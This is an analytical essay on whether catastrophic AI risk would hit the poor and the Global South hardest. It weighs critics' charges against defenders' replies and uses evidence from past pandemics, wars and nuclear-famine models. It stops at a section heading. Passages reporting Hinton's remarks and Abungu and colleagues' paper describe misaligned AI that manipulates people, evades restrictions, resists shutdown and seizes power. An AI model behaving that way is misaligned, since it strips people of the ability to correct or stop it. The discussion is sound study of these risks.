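# Arguments that catastrophic AI risk would fall hardest on the poor and marginalized

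## What are the critics' charges, and what is said in reply?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will kill or ruin people on a very large scale, in the worst case all of humanity. Many researchers and company leaders want governments to treat this risk as a priority. Feminist and decolonial critics object that the alarm serves privileged people and draws attention away from people AI already harms. Defenders reply, among other things, that an AI catastrophe would fall hardest on the poor and marginalized, the people the critics want to protect.

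### The exchange of May 2023

Specialists had argued over this for some years before a television interview brought the dispute to a wide audience. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, had just left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. In an interview on 2 May, Jake Tapper of CNN (2023) asked him whether he wished he had stood behind earlier whistleblowers such as Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google had forced out in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on AI's harms to marginalized people. Hinton replied that those critics had "rather different concerns" from his own, and that theirs "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

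Meredith Whittaker responded to Hinton's remark within days. Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, which runs a private messaging service. She left Google in 2019 after organizing staff against a military drone contract, though she and the company dispute whether she was pushed out. In the Fast Company interview *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she called it "stunning" that anyone would deny that present harms are existential, when Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs feel them most acutely. She heard Hinton's remark as a rich man saying that those harms were not existential to him.

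Hinton and Whittaker were using "existential" in different senses. Hinton meant a danger to the existence of humanity, which biased software plainly is not. Whittaker was talking about threats to the existence of particular people, which can come from a wrongful arrest or a drone strike. Their dispute also reflected a disagreement about how likely a machine takeover is. Whittaker described the scenario as "largely kind of made up" and pointed out that people can still unplug the servers.

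She also complained about whose warnings get heard. She said the earliest and most concrete warnings about AI had generally come from women, particularly Black women and women of colour, and that the public had found these warnings easy to ignore until the "father" of the field spoke up. Evidence about the likely victims of a catastrophe could show that Hinton's worry should concern poor people too, but it would not settle who should decide what gets worked on first.

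A feminist critique examines how gender, together with race, class and disability, shapes who gets hurt and whose warnings people believe. A decolonial critique traces present inequalities between countries to colonial rule, and examines who profits from a technology, who supplies its labour and materials, and who sets the agenda. These labels describe arguments, and a person can make either kind without adopting the label.

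### Four charges

**Privilege.** Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, told reporters she was upset that Hinton had stayed silent during his decade of influence at the company, especially after Gebru's removal. She considered it a privilege to be able to skip over the discrimination already happening (Fortune, 2023). The philosopher and journalist Émile P. Torres took the point further at the end of that month, when prominent scientists and executives signed an open letter on extinction from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. In comments collected in HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023), Torres argued that the elite cares about extinction because it would reach them too, while lesser dangers that fall on marginalized people attract no such signatures. This is a claim about motive, and the letter is at best suggestive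 evidence for it, since people who simply thought extinction the worst possible outcome would also have signed.

**False unity.** Warnings about the fate of "humanity" can hide how unequally people live and die. In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, doctoral researchers Singh and Vale object that the usual picture of existential risk comes from the rich North and overlooks how much more exposed and vulnerable people are in the Global South (the poorer and mostly formerly colonized countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific). Lechuga López and Lara (2026) argue in *The Invisibility Hypothesis* that debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, still often treats its social impact as the same for every population.

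Some critics argue that fear of AI catastrophe grew out of a family of futurist ideologies with roots in eugenics, and that this ancestry undermines the moral and intellectual standing of all research on catastrophic AI risk. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports this accusation in a catalogue of the grievances that researchers on AI's social harms and researchers on its catastrophic risks hold against each other.

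**Distraction.** The most frequent charge is that talk of catastrophe diverts attention and money from present harms. Singh and Vale applied it to funding, arguing that a largely Northern agenda decides which problems scholars study with limited resources. The charge has returned with each wave of alarm. In May 2026 the linguist Emily Bender said that AI companies use frightening claims to distract from environmental destruction and exploited labour, in remarks relayed by the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab (2026). That September Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote that the public, offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption, is expected to ignore data centres and war machines while executives grow rich.

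Gebru's own version, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), has a more definite mechanism. She argues that company leaders try to escape liability under existing law by marketing faulty systems as superintelligent and lobbying for the right to police themselves. She calls the result regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Researchers could test one part of this argument, the hypothesis that attention to AI catastrophe reduces attention to present harms, by examining news coverage, budgets and laws, but the claim about executives' motives is much harder to check.

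### The terms of the argument

Existential risk covers extinction, meaning the death of every human being, and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorted risks by how many people they affect and how severely they affect each one. Existential risks rank highest on both scales. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) explains that they reach nearly everyone alive, along with people not yet born, and that the effect on each person is "crushing". Besides extinction, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the AI examples of humanity's permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

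The broader sense of existential risk causes problems for both sides. Torres, in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, argues that people should not care about existential risk as Bostrom defines it, because the definition centers on a utopia of future digital people, 10<sup>58</sup> of them by Bostrom's estimate. Someone can agree with Torres and still very much want humanity to survive. Singh and Vale use the definition to challenge the people who usually invoke it. Bostrom counts as existential a future in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismally flawed way, and Singh and Vale propose that this should include a future in which escaping a hostile superintelligence led to ecological collapse and mass misery among vulnerable populations. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects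 even to the vaguer phrasing in common use, asking what outcomes could be similarly bad.

A sub-extinction catastrophe kills or ruins very many people but leaves survivors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses "catastrophic" only for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people today, and from which recovery is possible. The argument about the poor doesn't depend on that threshold, since an event that killed 50 million would raise the same questions. Torres uses "sub-extinction" more loosely, for any AI harm to marginalized people that falls short of killing everyone.

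Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. Hinton described to Tapper how this might happen: a system much smarter than its makers would have learned manipulation from them and would know how to program its way around restrictions. Loss of control could end in extinction, or leave survivors without power over their future. There are other routes to disaster, and an army with perfectly obedient AI weapons could also cause a catastrophe.

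Present harms are those AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance, exploited labour and use in war. For example, TIME describes how the Dutch tax authority relied on risk profiles made with AI systems, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments.

Disaster research supplies three more terms. A hazard is the damaging event, exposure is who or what stands in its way, and vulnerability is how badly it hurts those it reaches. Benthall applies the usual formula to AI:

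R = H × E × V

Here R is the risk, or expected loss; H is the probability of the hazard; E is the value of what lies in its path; and V is the share of that value the hazard would destroy. For example, a river might have a 1-in-50 chance of flooding in any year and two districts of 10,000 people on its banks. In the poorer district, 8,000 people live on low ground in flimsy houses, without sirens, and a flood kills 1 in 100 of those it reaches. In the richer one, only 2,000 live on low ground, in solid houses, and a flood kills 1 in 1,000. Expected deaths are 1.6 a year in the poorer district (0.02 × 8,000 × 0.01) and 0.04 in the richer (0.02 × 2,000 × 0.001). The poorer district's figure is forty times as high because four times as many people are exposed and each of them is ten times as vulnerable.

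If the disaster killed everybody, unlike the flood, exposure and vulnerability would be total in both districts. The two death tolls would be equal, and only the order of the deaths could differ. Much of the disagreement over who would suffer most arises because some speakers have in mind a disaster like the flood and others have in mind one that kills everybody.

### Four replies

Hinton gave the universalist reply minutes after his remark about Gebru. On the threat of AI taking over, he told Tapper, "we're all in the same boat". He compared it to a nuclear war that everyone loses, and thought China and the United States might agree on it for this reason. He did not expect agreement on robot soldiers to come as easily, so he was claiming a common interest in preventing takeover, not in AI policy generally. Torres accepts that if AGI kills everyone, marginalized groups lose too, but adds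 that they also lose if money pours into preventing hypothetical disasters while society keeps ignoring these groups.

The unequal-impact reply starts from the two districts. If an AI catastrophe resembled a flood more than the end of the world, poor and marginalized people would suffer first or worst, and preventing it would help them. The origins reply is that who first held a belief, and why, does not show whether it is true. Bristow and colleagues find this reply among researchers inside and outside AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), who think careful work on catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its originators believed.

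The no-rivalry reply is that the two kinds of work need not compete and that each can help the other. One argument, made in TIME, is that present and future harms share causes, including that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. An article in Inkstick proposes that the United Nations and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc made up mainly of Global South states, address existential and near-term risks together. The charge and this reply are compatible. *AI and the falling sky* (2024), a paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, argues that headlines about existential risk divert attention from immediate threats, but also recommends taking existential risk seriously alongside other urgent concerns.

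| Charge | Reply | What would have to be true for the reply to work |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege: the alarm reflects the fears of comfortable people | Unequal-impact: catastrophe would hit the poor first or hardest | Likely AI catastrophes leave survivors and follow existing inequalities |
| False unity: "humanity" hides inequality | Universalist: concern about extinction counts and protects everyone | The danger is one that nobody can buy a way out of, and the protection covers everyone |
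| Suspect origins: the worry grew from bad ideologies | Origins: a belief's source does not settle its truth | The case for the danger stands without the ideologies |
| Distraction: catastrophe takes attention and money from present harms | No-rivalry: the two kinds of work can help each other | Attention and money for one do not come out of the other |

Defenders also use the universalist reply against the charge of privilege, since a danger to everyone is not a concern of the rich alone. This reply is in tension with the unequal-impact reply, because anyone who gives the latter accepts the critics' point that disasters harm some people more than others. A defender can use both only by applying them to different events, saying that extinction would affect everyone equally but that any lesser disaster would not.

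None of the four replies answers the objection that catastrophe is too unlikely to be a priority. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the root disagreement is arguably about probability. People in alignment generally expect continued progress to eventually produce autonomous agents that no one can control, while those who study present harms consider the chance of this in the foreseeable future negligible or nil. In the formula, a hazard with a probability near zero produces a risk near zero, however exposed and vulnerable the poor may be. A critic who holds that view can accept that poor people would die first without changing their priorities. Bristow and colleagues warn, though, against sorting everyone into these two camps, which overlap and disagree internally. They also find that work on alignment leans towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future people, while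 work on present harms leans towards helping the worst off. Of the replies about who would suffer, only the unequal-impact one appeals directly to concern for the worst off.

### How often defenders make the unequal-impact reply

People who worry about catastrophic AI risk seem to seldom argue that it would fall hardest on the poor and marginalized. The question came up in a 2022 online discussion among effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and often ranks AI among the gravest problems. One participant wrote that they had never seen anyone argue that the underprivileged would suffer most from AGI. In the arguments they knew, people stressed that everyone was vulnerable. A second participant agreed that nobody worried about extinction argued that way. A third objected that an argument can be unpopular and still correct, and said that every transformative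 technology they could think of had hit people harder the lower they stood in society. They conceded, however, that the pattern might not hold for existential risk alone.

One thread is thin evidence, but a list compiled by Bristow and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It records alignment researchers' complaints about their critics, including that they dismiss catastrophe without sound argument, use insults such as "fearmongering", and unfairly attack ideology. It does not include the complaint that critics neglect a danger to the poor.

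Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) stated the argument clearly that December in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, a research group that works on AI safety, and Marie Victoire Iradukunda is a former fellow there. They and their co-authors expect the effects of highly capable AI to fall disproportionately on Global South countries with long-standing weaknesses such as fragile institutions and recurring war. They list extinction among the dangers, but their summary of it gives no particular reason why the Global South would fare worse. Their claim of unequal impact is firmer for the other dangers, which include armed conflict and economic decline.

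Other writing on AI and the Global South makes related but different arguments. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) examines whether Global South countries can influence the governance of catastrophic AI risk, which many observers had assumed they could not. The paper is more about power than casualties. Lechuga López and Lara fear that AGI could, at worst, leave already marginalized populations "functionally irrelevant to global systems". They say discussion of existential risk has tended to miss this danger, so it would be wrong to count them as defenders of that discussion.

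A critic might argue that the rarity of this reply supports the charge of privilege, because people motivated mainly by concern for the poor would have made the argument early. That inference about motives has some force, but it has no bearing on who would die in a catastrophe.

Some critics share this premise. Singh and Vale state that populations in the Global South are more vulnerable to existential risk, partly because of their post-colonial circumstances, and conclude that the military, economic and environmental harms AI causes there now, or will soon cause, deserve more concern than a future superintelligence. Abungu and colleagues point to similar vulnerabilities and urge everyone who cares about people in the Global South to try to influence how companies build the most capable systems.

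## Have past pandemics, wars and famines killed the poor first?

Singh and Vale, like Abungu and colleagues, rely on the premise that poorer countries are more vulnerable to catastrophe. AI has never killed people on the scale they have in mind, so the evidence for this premise has to come from older disasters. Pandemics, wars and famines are the closest comparisons, because several of the feared AI catastrophes would take one of these forms.

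### What "hit hardest" can mean

People who say that catastrophes hit the poor hardest may mean that the poor are affected earlier, die at higher rates, make up more of the dead, or recover more slowly if they survive. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. More than four-fifths of humanity lives in developing countries, so if a disaster killed people at random, more than four-fifths of the deaths would occur there. The poor's share of deaths points to special vulnerability only if it exceeds their share of the population.

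Who dies first matters to the argument mainly when people further from the disaster can use the delay to protect themselves, because otherwise dying later is no better than dying first.

Most of the figures compare countries, which is a crude way to compare rich and poor people. They don't show how a labourer in Lagos fared compared with a banker in the same city, and they group poor people in Chicago with the rich.

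### The influenza of 1918–20

Estimates of the death toll from the influenza pandemic that began in 1918 have risen over time. According to *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza*, assessments in the 1920s put it at about 21.5 million, while a 2002 estimate was around 50 million and possibly as high as 100 million. Many countries kept poor records of the deaths or none at all.

Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006), in *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, used data only from places with good death registers. These were 27 countries, 24 American states and 9 provinces of India, according to CIDRAP News (2006), a news service at the University of Minnesota. The researchers calculated each place's excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. They then used regression to estimate how much of the difference between places was explained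 by income per head and latitude, and applied the result to the world's 2004 population.

Excess deaths were 0.25% of the population in Wisconsin and 7.8% in India's Central Provinces and Berar, a 31-fold gap. Scientific American's *A Flu Pandemic Today Could Kill As Many As 80 Million People* gives the lowest figure as 0.2%, in Denmark. Income per head explained about half of the variation, and latitude had no significant effect. A 10% higher income was associated with 9 to 10% lower mortality, so a place with half the income of another could expect roughly twice the death rate.

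This is good evidence that the pandemic killed people in poor places at higher rates. Doctors in 1918 had no effective vaccine or antibiotics, so money must have protected people in other ways. Murray and colleagues suggest better nutrition, fewer other illnesses, better living conditions and nursing care. But half of the variation remained unexplained, and a correlation between places can't show how much extra money alone would have narrowed the gap.

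Murray and colleagues projected that a similar virus would have killed 62 million people in 2004, with a plausible range of 51 to 81 million, and that 96% of the deaths would have occurred in the developing world. That exceeds the developing world's share of the population. The gap is clearer in death rates. They expected 297,000 deaths in the United States, or about 1 in 1,000 Americans, compared with about 1 in 100 people worldwide.

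The projection is weaker than the historical finding behind it. Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 29% of the projected deaths, but the researchers had no adequate African death registers from 1918, so they estimated deaths there from the relationship between income and mortality. American health officials expected 1.9 million deaths at home in a pandemic like that of 1918, far more than the researchers projected. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, in a commentary summarized by CIDRAP News, thought it perhaps too optimistic to assume that the death rate in rich countries would be only a third of what it was in 1918. He also warned that nobody knew how such a virus would affect the 35 million people then living with HIV.

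Michael Osterholm, who directed the centre that publishes CIDRAP News, disputed the idea that only developing countries would suffer heavily. He argued that rich economies depend on just-in-time deliveries, that their hospitals have almost no spare capacity, and that factories abroad make about 80% of their medicines. People who know how to grow their own food might cope better with shortages. This kind of vulnerability hardly existed in 1918, so his argument can't be refuted with death registers from that time.

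The 1918 influenza is weak evidence that the poor died earlier. Its waves came at different times in different countries, and most of the deaths worldwide occurred within about four months that autumn.

### COVID-19 by country income

COVID-19 provides another test of the pattern, with better data. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.83 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, 2.74 times the number of COVID-19 deaths that countries had reported (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022, *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*). WHO later estimated 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to the end of 2023 (*World Health Statistics 2026*).

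The Pan American Health Organization's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* gives estimates of excess deaths in 2020–21 by country income. Lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India, Indonesia and Egypt, had 53% of the deaths but have about 42% of the world's people. Upper-middle-income countries had 28% of the deaths and high-income countries 15%. Low-income countries had 4%, which is less than their share of the world's population, a little under a tenth.

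The size of the gap also differs between two sets of death rates for the other three groups. The World Socialist Web Site (2022) reported the WHO rates below. The others come from *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which pooled 20 studies covering 79 countries.

| Country income group | Excess deaths per 100,000, WHO | Excess deaths per 100,000, pooled studies |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-middle | 236 | 133 |
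| Upper-middle | 168 | 150 |
| High | 177 | 76 |

In the pooled studies, middle-income countries lost people at nearly twice the rate of rich ones. In the WHO figures, upper-middle-income countries did slightly better than rich ones, and India accounts for much of the high rate in the lower-middle-income group. WHO estimates that India had 4.74 million excess deaths, with an uncertainty range of 3.31 to 6.45 million. Without India's deaths and its 1.4 billion people, the group's rate would be about 163 per 100,000, slightly below that of the rich countries.

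India's toll is evidence of what happens when a large, fairly poor country loses control of an epidemic, but a pattern that depends this heavily on one country is a weak basis for a general rule about income.

Poorer countries did not always have higher death rates from COVID-19 than richer ones. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, gives a higher global estimate of 18.2 million excess deaths. It finds the worst rate in Bolivia, at 735 per 100,000. Andean Latin America and eastern and central Europe were the worst-hit regions, while Australia, New Zealand and Singapore had fewer deaths than normal. Those three were exceptional even among wealthy places, since parts of Italy and the southern United States had very high rates.

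Few of the poorest countries count deaths promptly, so it is hard to know how they fared. WHO had monthly national data for only 6 of the 47 countries in its Africa region, compared with 51 of 53 in Europe, and had to estimate the rest with a statistical model. The pooled studies put Africa's excess mortality at 35 deaths per 100,000 people, but the uncertainty range runs from 42 fewer deaths than normal to 113 more.

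### The rich were hit first, and the poor for longer

Early in the pandemic, COVID-19 killed a larger share of people in rich countries than in poor ones. *The Burden of Malnutrition and Fatal COVID-19* compares countries ten weeks after each one's first reported death. By then the typical high-income country had recorded 32 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 9.3 in upper-middle-income countries, 3.9 in lower-middle-income ones and 2.4 in low-income ones. Weak testing in poor countries surely exaggerates this contrast, but nothing in these figures suggests that the poor died first.

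The pattern changed as rich countries learned to protect themselves. *Mortality in Four Waves of COVID-19 Is Differently Associated with Healthcare Capacities* compares mortality at the turning point of successive waves. In high-income countries, mortality in the second and third waves fell to less than 30% of its first-wave level. It fell only to about 90% in lower-middle-income countries and rose to 135% in low-income ones. Vaccines then widened the difference. *Assessing the burden of COVID-19 in developing countries*, by Levin, Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues, cites estimates that fewer than 10% of people in low-income countries had received a dose when most people in high-income countries had.

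The COVID-19 record can therefore support the unequal-impact reply only if the reply drops the word "first". The poor lacked the means to benefit from a delay. That disadvantage depends on a disaster being slow enough for someone to develop a defence, and on rich countries getting it sooner.

### How a young population hides vulnerability

Age complicates comparisons of COVID-19 deaths between countries, because the disease killed old people at far higher rates than young people and poor countries have young populations. In *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates*, Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues (2020) estimated what share of infected people would die in each region if regions differed only in age, sex and existing illnesses. Their estimates ranged from 0.11% in western sub-Saharan Africa to 1.07% in the high-income countries of Asia and the Pacific. Because these estimates don't account for weaker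 hospitals in poorer regions, the researchers treat them as lower bounds for poor countries.

Levin and colleagues used 62 blood-test studies from 25 developing countries, all with random samples of the population, to estimate how many people of each age had caught the virus, then compared infections with deaths. The overall fatality rate among infected people was about 0.5%, much the same as in rich countries. Among people of the same age, however, the rate was about twice as high in developing countries. The gap was widest among the young. An infected person in a developing country was 2.7 times as likely to die at age 20 as one in a rich country, about twice as likely at 60, and only modestly more likely at 80.

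Older people, for whom infection was most dangerous, were also less able to avoid it in developing countries. In rich countries they caught the virus much less often than younger adults, but in most of the developing countries studied, infection was about equally common at all ages. Levin and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of isolating grandparents in a slum or a village household.

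The risk formula R = H × E × V, where H is the hazard, E exposure and V vulnerability, shows how these findings combine. Suppose one 60-year-old lives outside Mumbai's slums and has medical care as good as that in a high-income country, while another lives in a slum and has care typical of a developing country. The virus reached the whole city, so H is the same for both. Levin and colleagues report that infection was about four times as common in the slums, so E is about four times as high. If we take V to be twice as high, based on their comparison of countries, the person in the slum has about 4 × 2 = 8 times the risk of dying.

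If the person in the slum is 40 instead, the result changes. On the curve that Levin and colleagues use for rich countries, an infected person of 60 is about 11 times as likely to die as one of 40. At 40, poor medical care raises the risk of death by a factor of roughly 2.3. The younger person's V is therefore 2.3 ÷ 11, or about 0.2 times the older person's, and their total risk is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 times the older person's. Slightly fewer people would die among 40-year-olds in the slum than among the same number of 60-year-olds outside it, even though each 40-year-old in the slum would face about nine times the risk of a comfortable person their own age. The example applies a difference between countries to one city, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate Mumbai's actual deaths.

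A simpler check is to compare only children, which removes most of the difference in age. By December 2020, COVID-19 had killed 2.77 children per million in low- and middle-income countries and 1.32 per million in high-income ones, according to *The differential impact of pediatric COVID-19*. Yet intensive-care admissions were much lower in the poorer countries, at 1.48 per million children compared with 18.8 in the richer ones.

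Under-reporting hides vulnerability too. One study in Zambia examined people who had died with COVID-19 symptoms and tested positive after death. It found that the national registry had recorded only 1 in 10 of them as COVID-19 deaths. Correcting for missing deaths raised Levin and colleagues' estimate of the fatality rate there from 0.23% to 1.96%, the highest in their sample. With a correction that large, the estimate depends heavily on how accurate the correction is. The studies also ended in February 2021, before vaccination had made much difference anywhere.

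Msemburi and colleagues partly account for age by dividing excess deaths by the number of deaths expected in a normal period. Germany and Iran have similar populations, but Germany had almost two and a half times as many deaths in 2019 because its people are older. An extra 100,000 deaths would therefore be a much larger percentage increase in Iran. Peru had the largest increase by this measure, with deaths 97% above normal, followed by Ecuador at 51% and Bolivia at 49%. The increase was 17% in WHO's European region and only 8% in its Africa region, though the African figure again depends mostly on modelling.

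A young population protects a country only against diseases that spare the young. The 1918 influenza killed mainly young adults, so a low median age did not protect poor countries from it. A future pandemic could spare the young or, like the 1918 influenza, kill mainly young adults.

### War and hunger

Most people killed by war or its side effects since the end of the Cold War have died in the Middle East or sub-Saharan Africa, above all in the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to *Environmental Health*. These regions hold roughly a fifth of the world's population, so their people also died at higher rates than people elsewhere. The first reason is that the wars took place there. People in Denmark were safe from the war in Congo because they were far away, regardless of how good Danish hospitals were.

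Vulnerability becomes a factor in the deaths that follow the fighting. *Environmental Health* attributes many more war deaths to indirect causes than to weapons, because war disrupts farming and trade and makes health care difficult to provide. It warns that none of these counts can be accurate. Families with savings, stored food or a way out of the country have some defence against such disruption. Poor countries also start with fewer clinics, so fewer closures would leave them with none.

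Earlier wars were fought in different places. The Thirty Years War of 1618–48 may have cut the population by a third or more in parts of Germany and eastern Europe. The leading industrial powers fought one another in the First World War, which killed around 10 million people, and the Second, which killed over 50 million. Many of the dead in the Second were Chinese and Soviet citizens who were poor by western European standards, but war also reached Germany, France and Japan despite their wealth and power. Recent war deaths are concentrated in poor countries because that is where wars have broken out since 1990, and the next large war could break out elsewhere.

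Hunger follows poverty more closely. In 2020 between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished, although farmers produced more than enough food for everyone. Even when there is enough food, people go hungry if they cannot grow it or afford to buy it. A disaster that raised food prices everywhere would harm these people quickly, even if it destroyed no crops where they lived.

### Famine after a nuclear war

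Researchers have modelled how a nuclear war could cause famine on an unprecedented scale. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the Earth for about a decade. *Extinction of the human species* reports that modellers disagree about how bad this would be. Xia and colleagues estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Reisner and colleagues expect the fires to produce and spread less soot, with milder consequences.

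Xia and colleagues ran six scenarios, with 5 to 150 million tonnes of soot. A climate model calculated the loss of light, warmth and rain. Other models used those results to estimate changes in harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, in grass for livestock, and in fish catches. The team assumed that people would use up all stored food in the first year and that countries would stop trading food. They then calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year at 1,911 kilocalories per person a day, and counted the rest as starving.

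The table shows four of the six scenarios. The three with the least soot are wars between India and Pakistan, and the fourth is a war among the major nuclear powers and their allies. The starvation figures are for a case in which people eat half of the grain now fed to animals, while the changes in national food supply are for a case in which farmers keep their livestock as usual.

| Soot, million tonnes | Killed by the bombs | Without food after two years | US food supply | Russia | UK | India | Pakistan |
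|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 million | 255 million | −11% | +1% | +1% | −5% | −1% |
| 16 | 52 million | 926 million | −46% | −62% | −30% | −5% | +16% |
| 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | −86% | −91% | −72% | −22% | −20% |
| 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | −99% | −99% | −89% | −67% | −85% |

In every nuclear war scenario, hunger kills 9 to 18 times as many people as the bombs do. But poor countries don't necessarily lose the most food, because in these models a country's harvest depends more on its location than on its wealth. Cooling damages farming most in the middle and high latitudes of the northern hemisphere, where many rich countries are. In the scenario with 47 million tonnes of soot, the United States loses 86% of its food supply and India loses 22%.

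India and Pakistan would fare worse than the model shows, because they are the countries at war in that scenario and the model leaves out radioactive contamination and the destruction of their roads, fields and cities. It covers only the effect of soot on food, so the comparison is most informative about countries that stayed out of the fighting.

Wealth and latitude are hard to separate among those countries. Australia fares best even in the worst scenario, chiefly because its wheat holds up in the model, and New Zealand also does relatively well. Both are rich, although Xia and colleagues think they would probably receive an influx of refugees from Asia and elsewhere. African and Middle Eastern countries would suffer badly because many import much of their food. Stopping trade would leave about 5% of the world's people without enough to eat even if every harvest were normal.

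Rich countries can also eat the grain they feed to animals, a reserve that poor countries lack. With 16 million tonnes of soot, the American food supply falls by 46% if farmers keep all their livestock, but barely falls if people eat half the feed. India feeds little grain to animals, so with 47 million tonnes of soot, the same change only reduces its loss from 22% to 18%. The reserve also helps the United States less as the soot increases. At 47 million tonnes, the country loses 79% of its food even if people eat half the feed.

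How food is distributed could change the outcome more than any of this. Xia and colleagues calculate that with 47 million tonnes of soot, the world would still produce enough for everyone to survive if people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing and shared food equally between countries. In their main calculation, 2.5 billion people starve because trade stops and people use food less efficiently. They think distribution would likely be inequitable both between and within countries. The unequal-impact reply is reasonable here, because the people with the least money and power are badly placed to get food in any shortage where some food remains.

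However, the model cannot confirm that argument. It assumes that each country distributes food to keep as many people alive as possible, so it leaves out any difference between rich and poor citizens. The billions of deaths it projects are therefore not evidence that the poor would die first.

In the largest scenario, the first people to die are in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, where strikes kill 360 million people immediately. Famine reaches the rest of the world over the following two years. By then most countries would have lost more than three-quarters of their people, which leaves much less room for inequality in death rates between them.

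### Recovery

Life expectancy after COVID-19 gives little support to the claim that poor countries recover more slowly. WHO reports that many lower-income regions have returned to or passed their pre-pandemic levels, while gaps remain in Europe and many higher-income countries. The Americas suffered the largest setback. But life expectancy is a narrow measure of recovery, since it leaves out debts, lost schooling and sold livestock. WHO also warns that armed conflict and natural disasters have reversed health gains in vulnerable places.

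Survivors sometimes end up better off than before. In the United States, income per person grew faster during the 1920s in states where the 1918 influenza had been more severe, even after adjusting for initial income, education and industry. That comparison covers only one rich country, and average income can rise without benefiting the poorest.

The Black Death of the mid-fourteenth century is the best-known case of a disaster that may have narrowed inequality. It killed so many workers in Europe that landlords had to compete for those who remained, and in 1351 the English Parliament responded with a law to hold wages down. Historians dispute how far the plague narrowed inequality and how long the effect lasted, because scarce workers gained only where they could bargain or leave. In much of eastern Europe, lords later bound peasants more tightly to the land. Wage records cover only survivors,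 so even a large rise in wages would not rule out higher death rates among the poor.

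## Through what steps would an AI catastrophe reach the poor first?

Past disasters often killed poor people at higher rates than rich people, but seldom clearly killed them first. Anyone who argues that an AI disaster would follow the same pattern has to explain where that particular disaster would start, how it would spread, who could escape it, and who could afford to rebuild. The answers differ a great deal between a pandemic, a war, a machine takeover and a slow economic decline.

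### Six paths and five vulnerabilities

Abungu and colleagues give the fullest account of these steps. They write about "highly capable AI", meaning systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people do and pursue long-term goals with little supervision. In 2024 they expected such systems within five to ten years. They usually pair something this AI could do anywhere with a weakness that many Global South countries already have.

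| Path | What highly capable AI could do | Existing vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Economic loss | Automate work that rich countries now buy from abroad | Economies that depend on exporting cheap labour and labour-intensive goods |
| Deadlier conflict | Make attacks cheaper, larger and possible for more groups | Frequent wars |
| Lasting authoritarianism | Automate surveillance, censorship and violent repression | Weak institutions and recent histories of dictatorship |
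| Manipulation | Persuade people through systems that know them well and seem like friends | High trust in technology and less schooling |
| Cultural subordination | Spread Western norms absorbed in training | Cultures with less global influence |
| Mass death | Pursue goals that conflict with human survival | None given |

AI could make authoritarian rule easier to establish because a dictator would depend less on soldiers and police officers, who sometimes overthrow their leader or refuse to fire on a crowd. AI systems would be less likely to do either, provided the dictator could control them. Courts, regulators and civil society groups might still resist, but in many Global South countries they are corrupt, short of money or under the government's influence. The argument is plausible, although China, one of the paper's main examples of AI surveillance, falls outside its definition of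 the Global South.

The argument about manipulation is weaker. Abungu and colleagues cite a survey in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in rich countries did. But a chatbot can manipulate only the people its messages reach, and AI use is still low in many poorer countries. For now, lower exposure may offset some of this vulnerability.

Abungu and colleagues' passage on mass death concerns misaligned AI, systems whose goals conflict with what people want. Such a system might resist being shut down, gather resources and power, and eventually disempower humanity or alter the environment to suit its computers. They call mass deaths in the Global South "particularly unjust" when the technology mainly benefits the North, which is a point about who imposes a risk. They give no reason why a misaligned system would kill a farmer in Malawi before an engineer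 in California, so their paper doesn't support the unequal-impact reply in the case of the disaster that most worries people like Hinton.

### Why Singh and Vale reach a different conclusion

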